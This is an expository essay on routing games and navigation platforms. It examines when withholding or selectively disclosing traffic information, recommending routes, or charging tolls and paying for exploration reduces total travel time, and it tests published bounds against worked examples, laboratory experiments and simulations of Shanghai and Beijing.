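Vasserman, Feldman and Hassidim (2015), in *Implementing the Wisdom of Waze*, study a service that knows the travel-time functions of *m* parallel links and advises a continuum of users who do not. They bound the ratio of the total travel time when users follow advice that is in their interest to the lowest possible total. For two links with affine travel times, the ratio is at most 8/7, compared with 4/3 when users have full information. The ratio stays below 4/3 for any fixed number of affine links but can approach 4/3 as the number grows. For travel times that can rise arbitrarily steeply, the ratio is at most *m*, whereas the price of anarchy with full information is unbounded.

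A small network shows where 8/7 comes from. One link always takes an hour and the other takes x hours with traffic x, but users cannot tell which is which. Total traffic is 2. The planner would put 1/2 on the congestible link and 3/2 on the constant one, for a total travel time of 1/4 + 3/2 = 7/4. Users would not follow recommendations that produce this split, because the constant link is slower and most of them would be sent to it. The link recommended to any one user would probably be the slower one, so switching would be better. The service can put at most half of the traffic on the constant link. At that limit, each link carries 1 and takes an hour, so the total travel time is 2 and the ratio is 2 ÷ (7/4) = 8/7.

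For m − 1 congestible links, one constant link and traffic of *m*, the same calculation gives 4m/(3m + 1), which is 1.25 for five links and 1.29 for ten. The more links there are, the smaller the share of traffic the constant link can take before users become suspicious.

### Hiding everything

A service that learns from its users' trips has a harder task, because someone must take an uncertain path before the service can learn about it. Li and Duan (2025) prove that, in their model with one arrival at a time, hiding all information makes the ratio of total travel times unbounded for any discount factor, even though it keeps users from collectively avoiding a path after one bad report.

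Users without information assume that each uncertain path is bad for a share x̄ of the time, the long-run average. They compare paths only by how fast traffic clears. They take the safe path if x̄ is at least (α − α_L)/(α_H − α_L). Otherwise, they pick an uncertain path at random.

In the proof, the uncertain path is always good and clears completely within a period, so uninformed users always take it. But it starts with a jam of, say, 1,000 minutes, while the safe path is empty. With Δℓ = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the uninformed users' discounted total is 1,000 + 9 = 1,009 minutes. The planner sends the first user down the safe path, and the jam is gone by the next period. The planner's total is at most 8.1 minutes, so the ratio is at least about 125. A longer initial jam would raise the ratio without limit.

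All the excess comes from one trip into a jam that could hardly have formed on this path in normal use. The example shows that users need a warning when something unusual has happened, but not that hiding information does much harm on an ordinary day.

### Selective disclosure

In *When Congestion Games Meet Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Li and Duan therefore propose selective information disclosure. The platform always recommends the path the planner would choose, and hides the hazard beliefs, past reports and past choices. It publishes current travel times only when an uninformed user would take an uncertain path but the planner prefers the safe one.

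| An uninformed user would take | The planner prefers | Does the platform publish travel times? |
|---|---|---|
| The safe path | The safe path | No |
| The safe path | An uncertain path | No |
| An uncertain path | The safe path | Yes |
| An uncertain path | An uncertain path | No |

An uninformed user's choice depends only on long-run averages, so it never changes on a given network. On a network where the uncertain paths are bad often enough, the platform never publishes travel times. On other networks, it publishes them whenever it recommends the safe path. In the example with the jam, the first user sees 1,000 minutes against 0 and takes the safe path.

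According to Li and Duan's theorem, total travel time under this scheme is at most 1/(1 − ρ/2) times the planner's, a factor that never exceeds 2. With ρ = 0.99 the limit is 1.98, while the total travel time of myopic users with full information can be about 100 times the planner's. In a simulation with two uncertain paths, selective disclosure reduced the average ratio to the planner's travel time from more than 10 to less than 2. If a user arrives in each period only with probability λ, Li and Duan (2025) replace ρ with ρ^(1/λ).

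### Why would anybody agree to explore?

The very large losses arise when selfish users stay on the safe path and the planner wants someone to leave it. The platform then gives users only a recommendation. A user who would otherwise take the safe path will follow the recommendation only if they believe the recommended path is at least as quick.

Li and Duan's proof compares average travel times. Suppose the safe path always takes ℓ_0. The planner could send everybody down it, so the average travel time under the best plan is at most ℓ_0. Trips on the safe path take exactly ℓ_0, so trips on uncertain paths must also average ℓ_0 or less. A user who knows only the recommendation to take an uncertain path expects this average travel time, and so has no reason to refuse.

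In the earlier example, the uncertain path alternates between costs of 0 and 3, and the safe path costs 1. Suppose the planner recommends the uncertain path again to the seventh user after each bad report. Between one bad report and the next, an average of four users take the uncertain path at a cost of 0 and one takes it at a cost of 3. The average cost of a trip there is about 0.6, so a user who gets the recommendation should accept it. The seventh user's expected cost is 1.8, which is more than the cost of the safe path, so anyone who knew they were seventh would refuse. The planner can get users to explore because they cannot tell an exploratory trip from a trip on a path that it already knows to be good.

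This argument needs conditions that may not hold.

- Users must not know when the last bad report came in. A driver who hears about an accident on the radio knows that a recommendation to go that way is an experiment.
- The platform must have been running for a long time. If a path's condition never changes, only the first user explores, and a user who knows that they are the first has no lucky predecessors to be confused with.
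- The safe path must take a constant time. In Li and Duan's model its travel time depends on how recently people used it, so the right comparison is with its travel time at the moment of the recommendation, which can be well below its value under constant use.

A service can sometimes persuade a user to try an uncertain option even if they know their place in the queue. In the example by Kremer and colleagues, the first option's reward lies between −1 and 5, and the second option gives 0 on average. A second person who sees the first result tries the second option only if that result is below 0, which happens one time in six. Suppose instead that only a service sees the result, and it recommends the second option whenever the result is below 1. A second person who gets this recommendation knows only that the first option gave between −1 and 1, or 0 on average, so they are willing to try the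 second. This happens one time in three, twice as often as when they see the result themselves.

### How firm is the limit of 2?

Li and Duan derive the bound from a network where informed users take the uncertain path too often. The uncertain path starts very slightly faster than the safe one, and constant use keeps its travel time at ℓ. Congestion on the safe path hardly clears, so its travel time also stays near ℓ while nobody uses it. The platform publishes these times because it wants the first user to take the safe path, but the user sees that the uncertain path is faster and takes it. Every later user does the same, so the discounted total travel time is ℓ/(1 − ρ).

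The planner sends the first user down the safe path, which gives the uncertain path time to clear. Li and Duan argue that later users still spend at least ℓ/2 each, so the planner's total is at least ℓ + ρℓ/(2(1 − ρ)). Dividing the selfish users' total by this bound gives 1/(1 − ρ/2).

But later trips can be shorter than that. If the uncertain path clears completely within a period, the second user finds it empty and has zero travel time. After that, constant use brings the travel time back to ℓ. The planner saves ρℓ in total, and the ratio is 1/(1 − ρ(1 − ρ)).

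| Discount factor ρ | Ratio in this example | Li and Duan's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 1.82 |

The published formula is therefore too low when ρ is below one half. Few applications discount the next user's time so heavily, and the ratio in the example stays well below 2. But the proof calculates the ratio for only one family of networks and assumes that family is the worst case. A limit of 2 for all networks is plausible, but this argument does not prove it.

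### Users who consult another service

A driver who also looks at a second app may see the travel times that the platform is hiding. Li and Duan (2025) suppose that a share φ of users relies on the platform alone, while the rest know everything and choose myopically. The bound becomes the larger of

1/(1 − ρ/2) and 1/(1 − (1 − φ)ρ).

The second expression comes from the network where no myopic user ever explores. Informed users keep taking the safe path until someone follows the recommendation, and that person's report then reaches everybody. If one user in ten relies on the platform alone, an average of nine users take the safe path before one follows the recommendation.

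| Share relying on the platform alone, φ | Bound with ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | 1.98 |
| 10% | 9.2 |
| 1% | 50 |
| 0 | 100 |

The guarantee does not weaken until informed users are in the majority, because exploration needs only one willing user at a time. This calculation assumes that the path stays good once a user finds that it is good. If conditions keep changing, the platform has to wait again for a willing user after every bad period.

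### Combining silence and advice

When a whole group arrives in each period, the platform has to control how many users take each path. Li and Duan (2024) first reject two simpler schemes. If the platform hides all information, the same expected number of users takes an uncertain path whatever its condition, and the total can be arbitrarily far above the planner's if the path is badly jammed. They conclude the same about only recommending the planner's path to each user, arguing that a user who is told to take a path learns only that at least one person is going there, which is little information in a large group.

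That argument leaves out how the platform chooses whom to send. If it picks users at random, each user is more likely to get the recommendation when the platform is sending many people. Commuters sent over the hills therefore raise their estimated probability that the road is good from 1/2 to 6/7. The same reasoning applies to a thousand commuters if the proportions are the same, so recommendations alone can work in large groups.

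Li and Duan's own scheme combines the two. In each period, the platform divides the users at random into two groups.

- It tells one group nothing. These users choose according to long-run averages.
- It gives each user in the other group a random recommendation. With probability p_L, this is a given uncertain path if the hazard belief there is below the threshold at which under-exploration begins, and with probability p_H if the belief is above it. The remaining probability goes to the safe path.

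Let P be the probability, from the users' point of view, that the hazard belief is below the threshold. The incentive condition is

p_L · P ≥ p_H · (1 − P).

By Bayes' rule, a user whom the platform sends to an uncertain path therefore thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the belief there is low. The platform then adjusts the group sizes to get as close as it can to the planner's numbers.

Suppose 100 users choose between the safe path and one uncertain path, with P = 0.6, p_L = 0.4 and p_H = 0.2. The condition holds because 0.24 is greater than 0.08. Suppose also that 80% of users who hear nothing take the uncertain path, and that the planner wants 60 users on it when the hazard belief is low and 35 when it is high.

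| | Low hazard belief | High hazard belief |
|---|---|---|
| Users who hear nothing | 50 | 25 |
| Of these, on the uncertain path | 40 | 20 |
| Users who get a recommendation | 50 | 75 |
| Of these, on the uncertain path | 20 | 15 |
| Total on the uncertain path | 60 | 35 |

In the example, more users hear nothing from the platform when the belief is low. A user who hears nothing should therefore raise the probability of a low belief from 0.6 to 0.75, but Li and Duan's proof assumes that it stays at 0.6.

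The incentive condition can also be too weak. A user with a 75% chance of saving 5 minutes and a 25% chance of losing an hour should refuse the recommendation. Li and Duan rule this out by arguing that the average gain on the good side of the threshold exceeds the average loss on the other side, but this is not true of every network. A platform could lower p_H to make its recommendations of uncertain paths more reliable, but it would then have less control over how many users explore.

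### Where the limit of 5/4 comes from

Li and Duan put the price of anarchy under this scheme at

1 + 1/[2(m + 1)(1 + mV/n)],

where *n* is the average number of users per period and V is the error cost at the planner's number of reporters per path. The ratio is below 5/4 for a finite group, and for a very large group it tends to 5/4 with one uncertain path and to 1 as *m* grows. Li and Duan add that no other scheme based on information can do better.

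The worst case in the proof is a period in which all uncertain paths are good and everybody knows it, so there is no information left to hide. Suppose the error cost is negligible and an uncertain path costs each user the number of users on it. The *n* users spread evenly over the *m* uncertain paths, at a cost of *n*/*m* each. The safe path costs *n*/*m* even when empty, so nobody has a reason to take it.

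The planner sends n/(2(m + 1)) users down the safe path to relieve the others. This reduces the total from n²/m to n²(4m + 3)/(4m(m + 1)), and the ratio is

4(m + 1)/(4m + 3).

| Uncertain paths, *m* | Li and Duan's formula | Calculation for one period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.02 |

The two columns differ because of the last step in Li and Duan's proof. Their expression for the ratio contains the difference in cost between the safe path and an uncertain one. They insert n/m, the difference when both paths are empty. When users are distributed as the planner chooses, the difference is only n/(2m), and substituting this value also gives 4(m + 1)/(4m + 3).

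Their worst case also leaves out delay that carries over to later periods, although the model includes it. Suppose 100 users arrive per period, and the single uncertain path is always good but clears slowly, so 90% of its delay remains in the next period. If everybody takes it, the delay from earlier traffic settles at 900 and each user's total delay is 1,000. Suppose also that the safe path has a delay of 1,000 when empty, so nobody wants to switch. Sending 45 users down the safe path and leaving 55 on the uncertain one would reduce the long-run total delay per period from 100,000 to 77,275.

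The ratio is 1.29, which is above 5/4, and no information scheme can reduce it because the users have nothing to learn. If the path clears even more slowly, the ratio approaches 4/3 for any number of uncertain paths. The scheme may still perform well on many networks, but it does not guarantee a ratio of at most 5/4 across the whole model.

### A toll for crowding

Tolls can help in such cases because they change what a trip costs, whatever the user knows. The standard toll equals the delay that one more user causes everybody else, x·c′(x), at the planner's level of traffic. A user who pays it faces the full cost of the trip and makes the same comparison as the planner.

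In Pigou's network, the congestible path takes x hours when a fraction x of users take it, so c′ is 1. The planner wants half of the users on this path, so the toll is ½ × 1, equivalent to half an hour. Users join the path until its travel time plus the toll equals the one hour the other path takes. This happens when x + ½ = 1, so x = ½. The average travel time falls from an hour to 45 minutes, and the price of anarchy falls from 4/3 to 1.

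The toll alone does not make users better off. Those on the congestible path travel for half an hour and pay the equivalent of another half-hour, while the others still travel for an hour. The gain is all in the revenue, which is equivalent to 15 minutes per user. If the authority shares the revenue equally among all users, everyone is 15 minutes better off than without the toll.

A toll worth two minutes on the ring road is enough to keep the ten commuters at the planner's split, with seven on the ring road (22 minutes) and three on the hill road (24 minutes). Counting the toll as time, both roads then take 24 minutes, and a commuter who switched in either direction would face 25. If risk-neutral users know only the odds, as the commuters do here, the authority can calculate the toll from expected travel times.

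### A payment for exploration

When users learn from one another, a trip on an uncertain path also produces a report. The planner's rule from Li and Duan's model, ℓ_i < ℓ_0 + ρ(Q_0 − Q_i), covers both effects, because Q_0 and Q_i are the future costs after a trip on the safe path and on path i. A selfish user will follow the same rule if the platform pays them

ρ(Q_0 − Q_i)

for taking path i. If this amount is negative, it is a toll. In the earlier example with two users and a travel time of 10 on the safe path, the planner accepts up to 12 on the uncertain path when it is probably bad, and less than 8 when it is probably good. The first user should get a payment worth 2 in one case and pay a toll worth 2 in the other.

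The payment needed to induce exploration is often only a small part of what the report is worth. Suppose the uncertain path is permanently good or bad, traffic slows nobody, the safe path takes 1, and a first trip on the uncertain path takes M on average. The platform has to pay the first user M − 1. If the path is bad with probability p, the report is worth ρ(1 − p)/(1 − ρ) to later users, which is 49.5 when ρ = 0.99 and p = 0.5.

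| Average time of the first trip, M | Payment needed | Total without the payment | Total travel time with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.01 | 100 | 50.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 100 | 54.5 |
| 20 | 19 | 100 | 69.5 |
| 50 | 49 | 100 | 99.5 |

In the first row, a payment worth 1% of a trip roughly halves the total. Later users need no payment because they already know which path is better.

Later users could cover the cost. With M = 20, the platform needs 19. The discounted number of later users is 99, so charging each of them about 0.19 would be enough, while the report saves each of them 0.5 on average. If the platform charged only when the path turned out to be good, the charge would be about 0.38 per user, for a saving of 1.

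If conditions change, the platform has to pay repeatedly. On the path that alternates between costs of 0 and 3, it would pay every seventh user about 0.8 to accept an expected cost of 1.8. Averaged over all users, the payments come to 0.07 per trip, and the average cost of a trip falls by 0.18.

### Money or information?

On that last network, recommendations from a long-running platform would achieve the same exploration without payments. This is the main argument for information, and Li and Duan (2025) give it as their reason for avoiding payments. Navigation platforms seldom charge their users, billing for every trip is cumbersome, and a scheme that involves no money cannot run a deficit.

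The effect of a toll also depends on how much each driver values time. To avoid a five-euro toll, a driver who values an hour at ten euros would accept a delay of up to half an hour, but one who values it at forty would accept only seven and a half minutes. An authority therefore has to know how much its users value their time to set the right toll, which a recommendation in minutes does not require.

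Payments are fairer than recommendations. When the platform recommends exploring, the seventh user loses 0.8 on average so that others can gain, without having agreed to it. If the same people travel every day and the platform picks explorers at random, the losses even out and everybody gains over time. But a visitor who explores on a single trip has no later trips to make up the loss. With a payment of M − 1, the explorer loses nothing on average.

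Payments also lead users to the right choice when the platform publishes everything it knows, because they make the uncertain path worth taking even for a user who understands why it looks slow. The platform does have to check that the user made the trip and reported honestly. Hidden recommendations work only as long as users cannot work out which trips are experiments. Users may suspect the advice after a few slow trips, compare it with another app's, or learn from other drivers that the platform gave them different routes that morning. If they stop trusting the platform, it also loses their reports.

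## Do the conditions behind the large losses hold on real roads?

Selfish routing can take ten or a hundred times as long as the best plan only if several things are true at once. Drivers must never try the uncertain path, whether by chance, from preference or because the safe path is full. The path's bad condition must be rare and very severe, and delays to later users must count almost as much as delays now. Navigation services must also send every driver down the path that currently looks quickest. On busy roads, some drivers probably do try the uncertain path. Li and Duan fitted their models to traffic data from two cities, where bad conditions were mostly common and always mild.

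### When the safe path fills up

*Social Learning in Nonatomic Routing Games* (Macault, Scarsini and Tomala, 2020) models a continuum of users whose total traffic varies at random each period. Each user makes a single trip and takes the path with the lowest expected time. Afterwards, everyone can see the traffic and travel time on every path that was used. The condition of the network is unknown at first and never changes.

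Suppose the safe path takes one minute for every hundred cars on it. The uncertain path is equally likely to be in good or bad condition. It takes one minute per hundred cars in good condition and 20 minutes more in bad condition, so it averages 10 minutes when empty. When there are fewer than 1,000 drivers, they all take the safe path. On the first morning with more than 1,000, some switch to the uncertain path, and their travel times permanently reveal its condition.

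Macault and colleagues prove a general version of this for series-parallel networks, which include any set of parallel paths. They assume that travel time on each path grows without limit as traffic approaches the path's capacity. They also assume that total traffic sometimes comes arbitrarily close to the network's capacity or, if capacity is unlimited, exceeds any given level. Drivers then eventually divide among the paths as if they knew the condition. If every lower level of traffic can also occur, they learn the condition itself.

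For parallel paths, drivers who refuse to explore therefore start exploring on a busy enough day, without any planner or payment. The theorem doesn't show how long this takes. In the example, suppose traffic follows an exponential distribution, with many quiet mornings and a few very busy ones. If the average is 500 cars a morning, traffic exceeds 1,000 about once in seven mornings. If the average is 250, this happens about once in 55 mornings, and if it is 100, about once in 60 years.

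The worst cases in earlier sections all rule out overflow. A safe path with a constant travel time never becomes slow enough to make anyone leave it. In Li and Duan's worst case for single arrivals, the safe path never takes more than 100 minutes, because at most one user arrives per period. In the example with seven users, the travel time on the safe path is 107 when all of them take it, the same as on an empty uncertain path. If nine users arrived one day, the travel time on the safe path would be 109, and one of them could reduce their own to 108 by trying the uncertain path.

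Overflow helps less if conditions change, because it reveals only the present condition. On a busy morning, drivers can discover a lane closure that lasts all week, but not tomorrow's black ice. Overlapping routes can also prevent learning. Macault and colleagues prove that on any network that is not series-parallel, there are travel-time functions for which drivers never learn what they need to know, however traffic varies. In the network of Braess's paradox, for example, heavy traffic can make the connecting link less attractive instead of more.

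### Curious drivers and cautious ones

Even without overflow, a few curious drivers are enough to reduce the loss. In the earlier traffic-free example, the safe path costs 1 and the uncertain path is permanently bad with probability 0.01. With ρ = 0.99, selfish users who never try the uncertain path incur about 50 times the planner's cost. That ratio would be lower if each user had some chance of trying the path until someone found out whether it is good.

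| Chance that a user tries the path | Selfish total | Ratio to the planner's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 46 |
| 1% | 51 | 26 |
| 10% | 10 | 5.1 |
| 15% | 7.2 | 3.6 |

People do take paths that they would avoid in equilibrium. Wijayaratna, Dixit and colleagues (2017), in *An experimental study of the Online Information Paradox*, had 12 groups of 12 people choose among three routes for money. One route included a shortcut that normally cost 1 but cost 20 in the one round out of five when there was an incident. In equilibrium nobody takes this route, because it costs 16.8 on average and the other two cost 16. Without advance information, an average of 1.8 of the 12 people (15%) took it. If they chose independently, the route would have been empty in only about one round in seven.

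Wijayaratna and colleagues suggest that these participants were hoping for a quick trip. The habit seems to have faded, since the group's average total cost over the last three of the 20 rounds was 194.8, close to the 192 predicted for equilibrium. Where conditions last, even early trials would be useful, because later users could learn from them. But the route looked only 5% slower than the others, and nobody might try a road that looks twice as slow.

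Outside the laboratory, drivers also choose roads for reasons other than speed. Somebody who lives on the hill road, for example, will use it and report on it whatever the forecast. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020) warns against treating laboratory results as facts about real traffic, because minimising travel time is not necessarily drivers' main aim.

Preferences can also work against exploration. In *Empirical Study of Effect of Dynamic Travel Time Information*, Wang and Rakha (2020) observed on real roads that inexperienced drivers preferred a faster, less reliable route to a slower, more reliable one, but became more willing to take the reliable route as they gained experience. The study had only 20 drivers, so the evidence is thin. In the laboratory experiment in *Which road do I take?*, participants with real-time information learned faster and were at first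 more willing to take risks than those without it. Navigation apps may therefore encourage some exploration by informing people.

Because traffic is heavy, even a small share of curious drivers would try the uncertain paths often. Li and Duan measured 121 cars every five minutes at the gate of Beijing's Palace Museum. If 1% of those drivers were curious, they would make more than one trial in that time. A quiet country road at night comes closer to the worst case, as does software that always sends data over the link with the lowest estimated delay.

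### Does information help people in experiments?

The models also assume that people who know more about the paths respond as the theory predicts for selfish users. Laboratory experiments mostly support these predictions, including that information can make everyone's trip slower.

In *Pre-trip information and route-choice decisions with stochastic travel conditions*, Rapoport, Gisches and colleagues (2014) had people choose repeatedly between two routes that slow with traffic and whose capacities vary at random. In some rounds, participants learned the condition of each route before choosing. Each treatment lasted 80 rounds, according to Wijayaratna and colleagues. The information raised total travel costs when the two capacities rose and fell together, but lowered them when the capacities varied independently.

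Lindsey, Daniel and colleagues (2014) had predicted both results in a companion paper of the same title. The rise in costs occurs only if one route is faster when empty and travel times rise more and more steeply with traffic. The contrast between the two results matters for a network with several uncertain paths, because learning that one hill road is icy helps drivers choose another, but they have no better hill road to take if the whole range is icy. Rapoport and colleagues also found that participants who changed routes more often earned less.

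In the experiment by Wijayaratna and colleagues, letting participants check for an incident just before the shortcut also raised the average total cost, from 210.6 to 219.2, close to the predicted 216. The total was higher with information in 11 of the 12 groups. On days without an incident, about five people took the shortcut and slowed everyone on its first and last stretches, which it shares with the other two routes. But information also reduced the standard deviation of the totals from 24.9 to 15.5, and it helped when there was an incident.

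In these experiments, everyone was told the conditions. The evidence is less favourable to openness when people learn from other people's trips. In *Information impacts on route choice and learning behavior in a congested network*, real-time news of incidents made trips shorter and more reliable, while showing participants the travel times on routes they had not taken made trips longer and less reliable. Results were best when participants received the news without those travel times. This fits the theoretical finding that publishing every report is not always best, though the experiment did not test whether openness discouraged exploration.

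People value information they can use themselves. In a 2014 experiment by Lu and colleagues, which Wijayaratna and colleagues describe, 90% of participants chose paths on which they would receive information about the road ahead. The difficulty in the models is that the information from a trial helps only other drivers.

### Simulations of Shanghai and Beijing

Li and Duan tested each of their two models on a real road network with data from Baidu Maps, a Chinese navigation service. They classified some roads as safe and others as uncertain, estimated how often the uncertain ones switched between light and heavy traffic, and simulated drivers on the network.

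The Shanghai trip runs from the main station to the Bund and then to Shanghai Tower. On each half, drivers choose between a safe route and an uncertain one. In Beijing, visitors leaving the Palace Museum for the National Stadium choose among three routes, two of which share their first streets.

| | Shanghai | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic data | 728 readings, two minutes apart, weekend peak hours | 432 readings, five minutes apart, public holidays |
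| Simulated arrivals | One driver in 95% of periods | About 121 cars per period |
| Simulated runs | 100, each of 202 minutes | 50, each of 155 minutes |
| Myopic routing, cost above the optimum | More than 100% | About 90% |
| Hiding all information | More than 180% | About 125% |
| Li and Duan's scheme | At most 20% | Less than 5% |

The scheme in Shanghai is selective disclosure, which shows travel times only when drivers would otherwise overuse an uncertain path. The scheme in Beijing gives some drivers no information and the rest random recommendations.

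These are simulations fitted to traffic data, and no driver in either city received a recommendation from Li and Duan's platform. The simulated drivers behave exactly as the model assumes, and the planner they are compared with knows the model's parameters. The results therefore show that the schemes can work well on networks less extreme than the worst case, if the model describes traffic and drivers correctly.

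The model's assumption of at most one arrival per period is hard to accept for Shanghai, because Li and Duan set the period at two minutes and far more than one car enters a main road in that time. The Beijing simulation, with its 121 cars, is more realistic in this respect.

Even the simulated losses are much smaller than the theory allows. With the Shanghai values of 0.95 for both the arrival probability and the discount factor, Li and Duan's lower bound on the price of anarchy is about 19, while myopic routing in the simulation costs a little over twice the optimum. (The bound for groups is below 2, and the Beijing result is close to it.)

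Some of this loss comes from crowding rather than too little exploration. Li and Duan also ran the Beijing simulation with different discount factors. With a factor of 0, later trips don't count and a report has no value, yet myopic routing was still over 20% worse than the optimum, so that excess must come from crowding. With a factor of 1, the excess was over 90%, but the increase includes both the value of missing reports and the delay that traffic leaves behind for later drivers. Li and Duan do not separate the two.

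### Are bad conditions rare and severe?

In the worst case for single arrivals, a path that is in bad condition 1% of the time needs bad periods that multiply the delay by 100. In the fitted models, a bad period multiplies the delay by only about 1.5 in Shanghai and 1.3 in Beijing, and a good period multiplies it by 0.3 in both cities. The switching probabilities that Li and Duan estimated imply that each of the four uncertain roads in Shanghai is in bad condition roughly half the time. In Beijing the shares are 11%, 19%, 39% and 94%.

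If good and bad periods are equally likely, the expected delay on an unused Shanghai road falls by a tenth every two minutes, so selfish drivers eventually return. In Beijing, only Jianxiang Bridge, the road with the 94% figure, would look worse the longer it went unused, and drivers who avoid it are usually right to do so.

In Li and Duan's worst-case network, the ratio also stays below the factor by which a bad period multiplies the delay, no matter how much weight future delays are given. If that factor is 1.5, the loss from never exploring in such a network could not exceed 50%.

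The data cannot rule out rare disasters, however. The Shanghai sample covers three hours, or 91 readings per road. A condition that occurs 1% of the time would appear in about one of those readings, and the fitted model would average it in with ordinary congestion. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues describe a severe jam on China's G110 highway in August 2010 that stretched for 100 kilometres and lasted at least ten days, with some drivers reportedly stuck for up to five. But drivers hear about a jam like that without having to explore, and the worst case requires a road that they keep avoiding long after it has cleared.

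### How much does the future count?

A planner has little reason to care less about a delay an hour from now than about one now, so a discount factor close to 1 per period is realistic. The Shanghai simulation uses 0.95 per two-minute period, which is surprisingly low because it gives a delay an hour later only about a fifth of the weight of a present one. The value for Beijing, 0.98 per five minutes, gives the later delay almost four fifths of the weight.

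In practice, reports have limited value because they soon go out of date. Shanghai's North-South Elevated Road stays in the same condition for about 20 minutes on average, and Middle Yincheng Road for less than six. A report from either is of little use to drivers who set out an hour later, even if the planner gives them as much weight as current drivers. The North-South Elevated Road is much like the earlier example of a path that was good half the time and had a 10% chance of changing per period, where the price of anarchy was only 1.39 with ρ = 0.99.

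That example had one user per period. Heavier traffic makes each report more valuable because more drivers can use it. At the Beijing rate, almost 500 cars set out during the 20 minutes a report stays useful, and all of them would lose if nobody explored. But more cars also make it more likely that one is already on the road in question.

### Do navigation services send everyone down the quickest path?

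Li and Duan assume, without measuring it, that Google Maps and Waze use myopic routing, so their simulated losses of 90% and more are not estimates of the losses these services cause. Waze's president admitted that Waze does some exploring. How often it does so is not public, and neither company's routing rules are open to inspection.

The schemes that would replace myopic routing depend on drivers following advice. Zhu and Savla (2022), in *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games*, tested whether people do so with 33 students, who each made 100 choices among three parallel routes. In each round, the computer drew one of five traffic conditions at random. Participants saw the travel times under each condition, but not which one applied. They also saw a private recommendation and a rating based on how useful earlier participants had found the advice. The other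 drivers were simulated. By the end, the rating was close to its maximum and participants followed nearly all recommendations.

However, the experiment's design made compliance likely. Zhu and Savla told participants to follow the advice more often when its rating was higher, and up to half of each person's pay depended on choosing as earlier participants had. Following the recommendations was also in the participants' own interest on average. Because the computer drew a new condition in every round, participants were never advised to take a slow route so that later drivers could learn from it. The experiment doesn't address whether drivers would accept that kind of advice for long.

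### How inefficient are city networks?

For whole cities, researchers have mostly compared selfish routing with the optimum when travel times are known. The excess of about 0.5% for Sioux Falls at median traffic is low but not unusual. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues cite work by Youn and colleagues (2008) on Boston, New York and London, where the price of anarchy is 1 in light traffic, rises unevenly as traffic grows and finally returns to 1. They also cite Monnot and colleagues (2017), who used data on thousands of students' journeys in Singapore to estimate an upper limit of between 1.11 and 1.22 for the price of anarchy there. This is below the 4/3 of Pigou's two-path network.

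For the travel times a + b·x⁴ common in road engineering, the price of anarchy reaches its worst case of 2.15 only when traffic never slows one road and there is just enough traffic to make the other equally slow. Most alternatives to a busy city street also slow down as traffic grows.

Traffic is also seldom at the level that causes the largest loss. In very heavy traffic the fixed time a hardly matters, so selfish drivers divide among the routes in nearly the same way as the planner would divide them. The same is true on almost empty roads. The two divisions differ much only at intermediate levels, and different trips across a city reach this range at different amounts of traffic. When the loss is largest for trips between one pair of districts, trips between other pairs are close to the optimum, so the city's average loss stays low. This would also explain why O'Hare and colleagues (2016),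 cited by Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues, found several peaks in the price of anarchy as traffic increased.

These low figures are consistent with the simulated losses in Shanghai and Beijing, which include changing conditions and delay that carries over to later drivers. The Sioux Falls calculation assumes that every driver knows the correct travel time for every road, so it leaves out any time drivers lose by avoiding a road they wrongly believe is slow.
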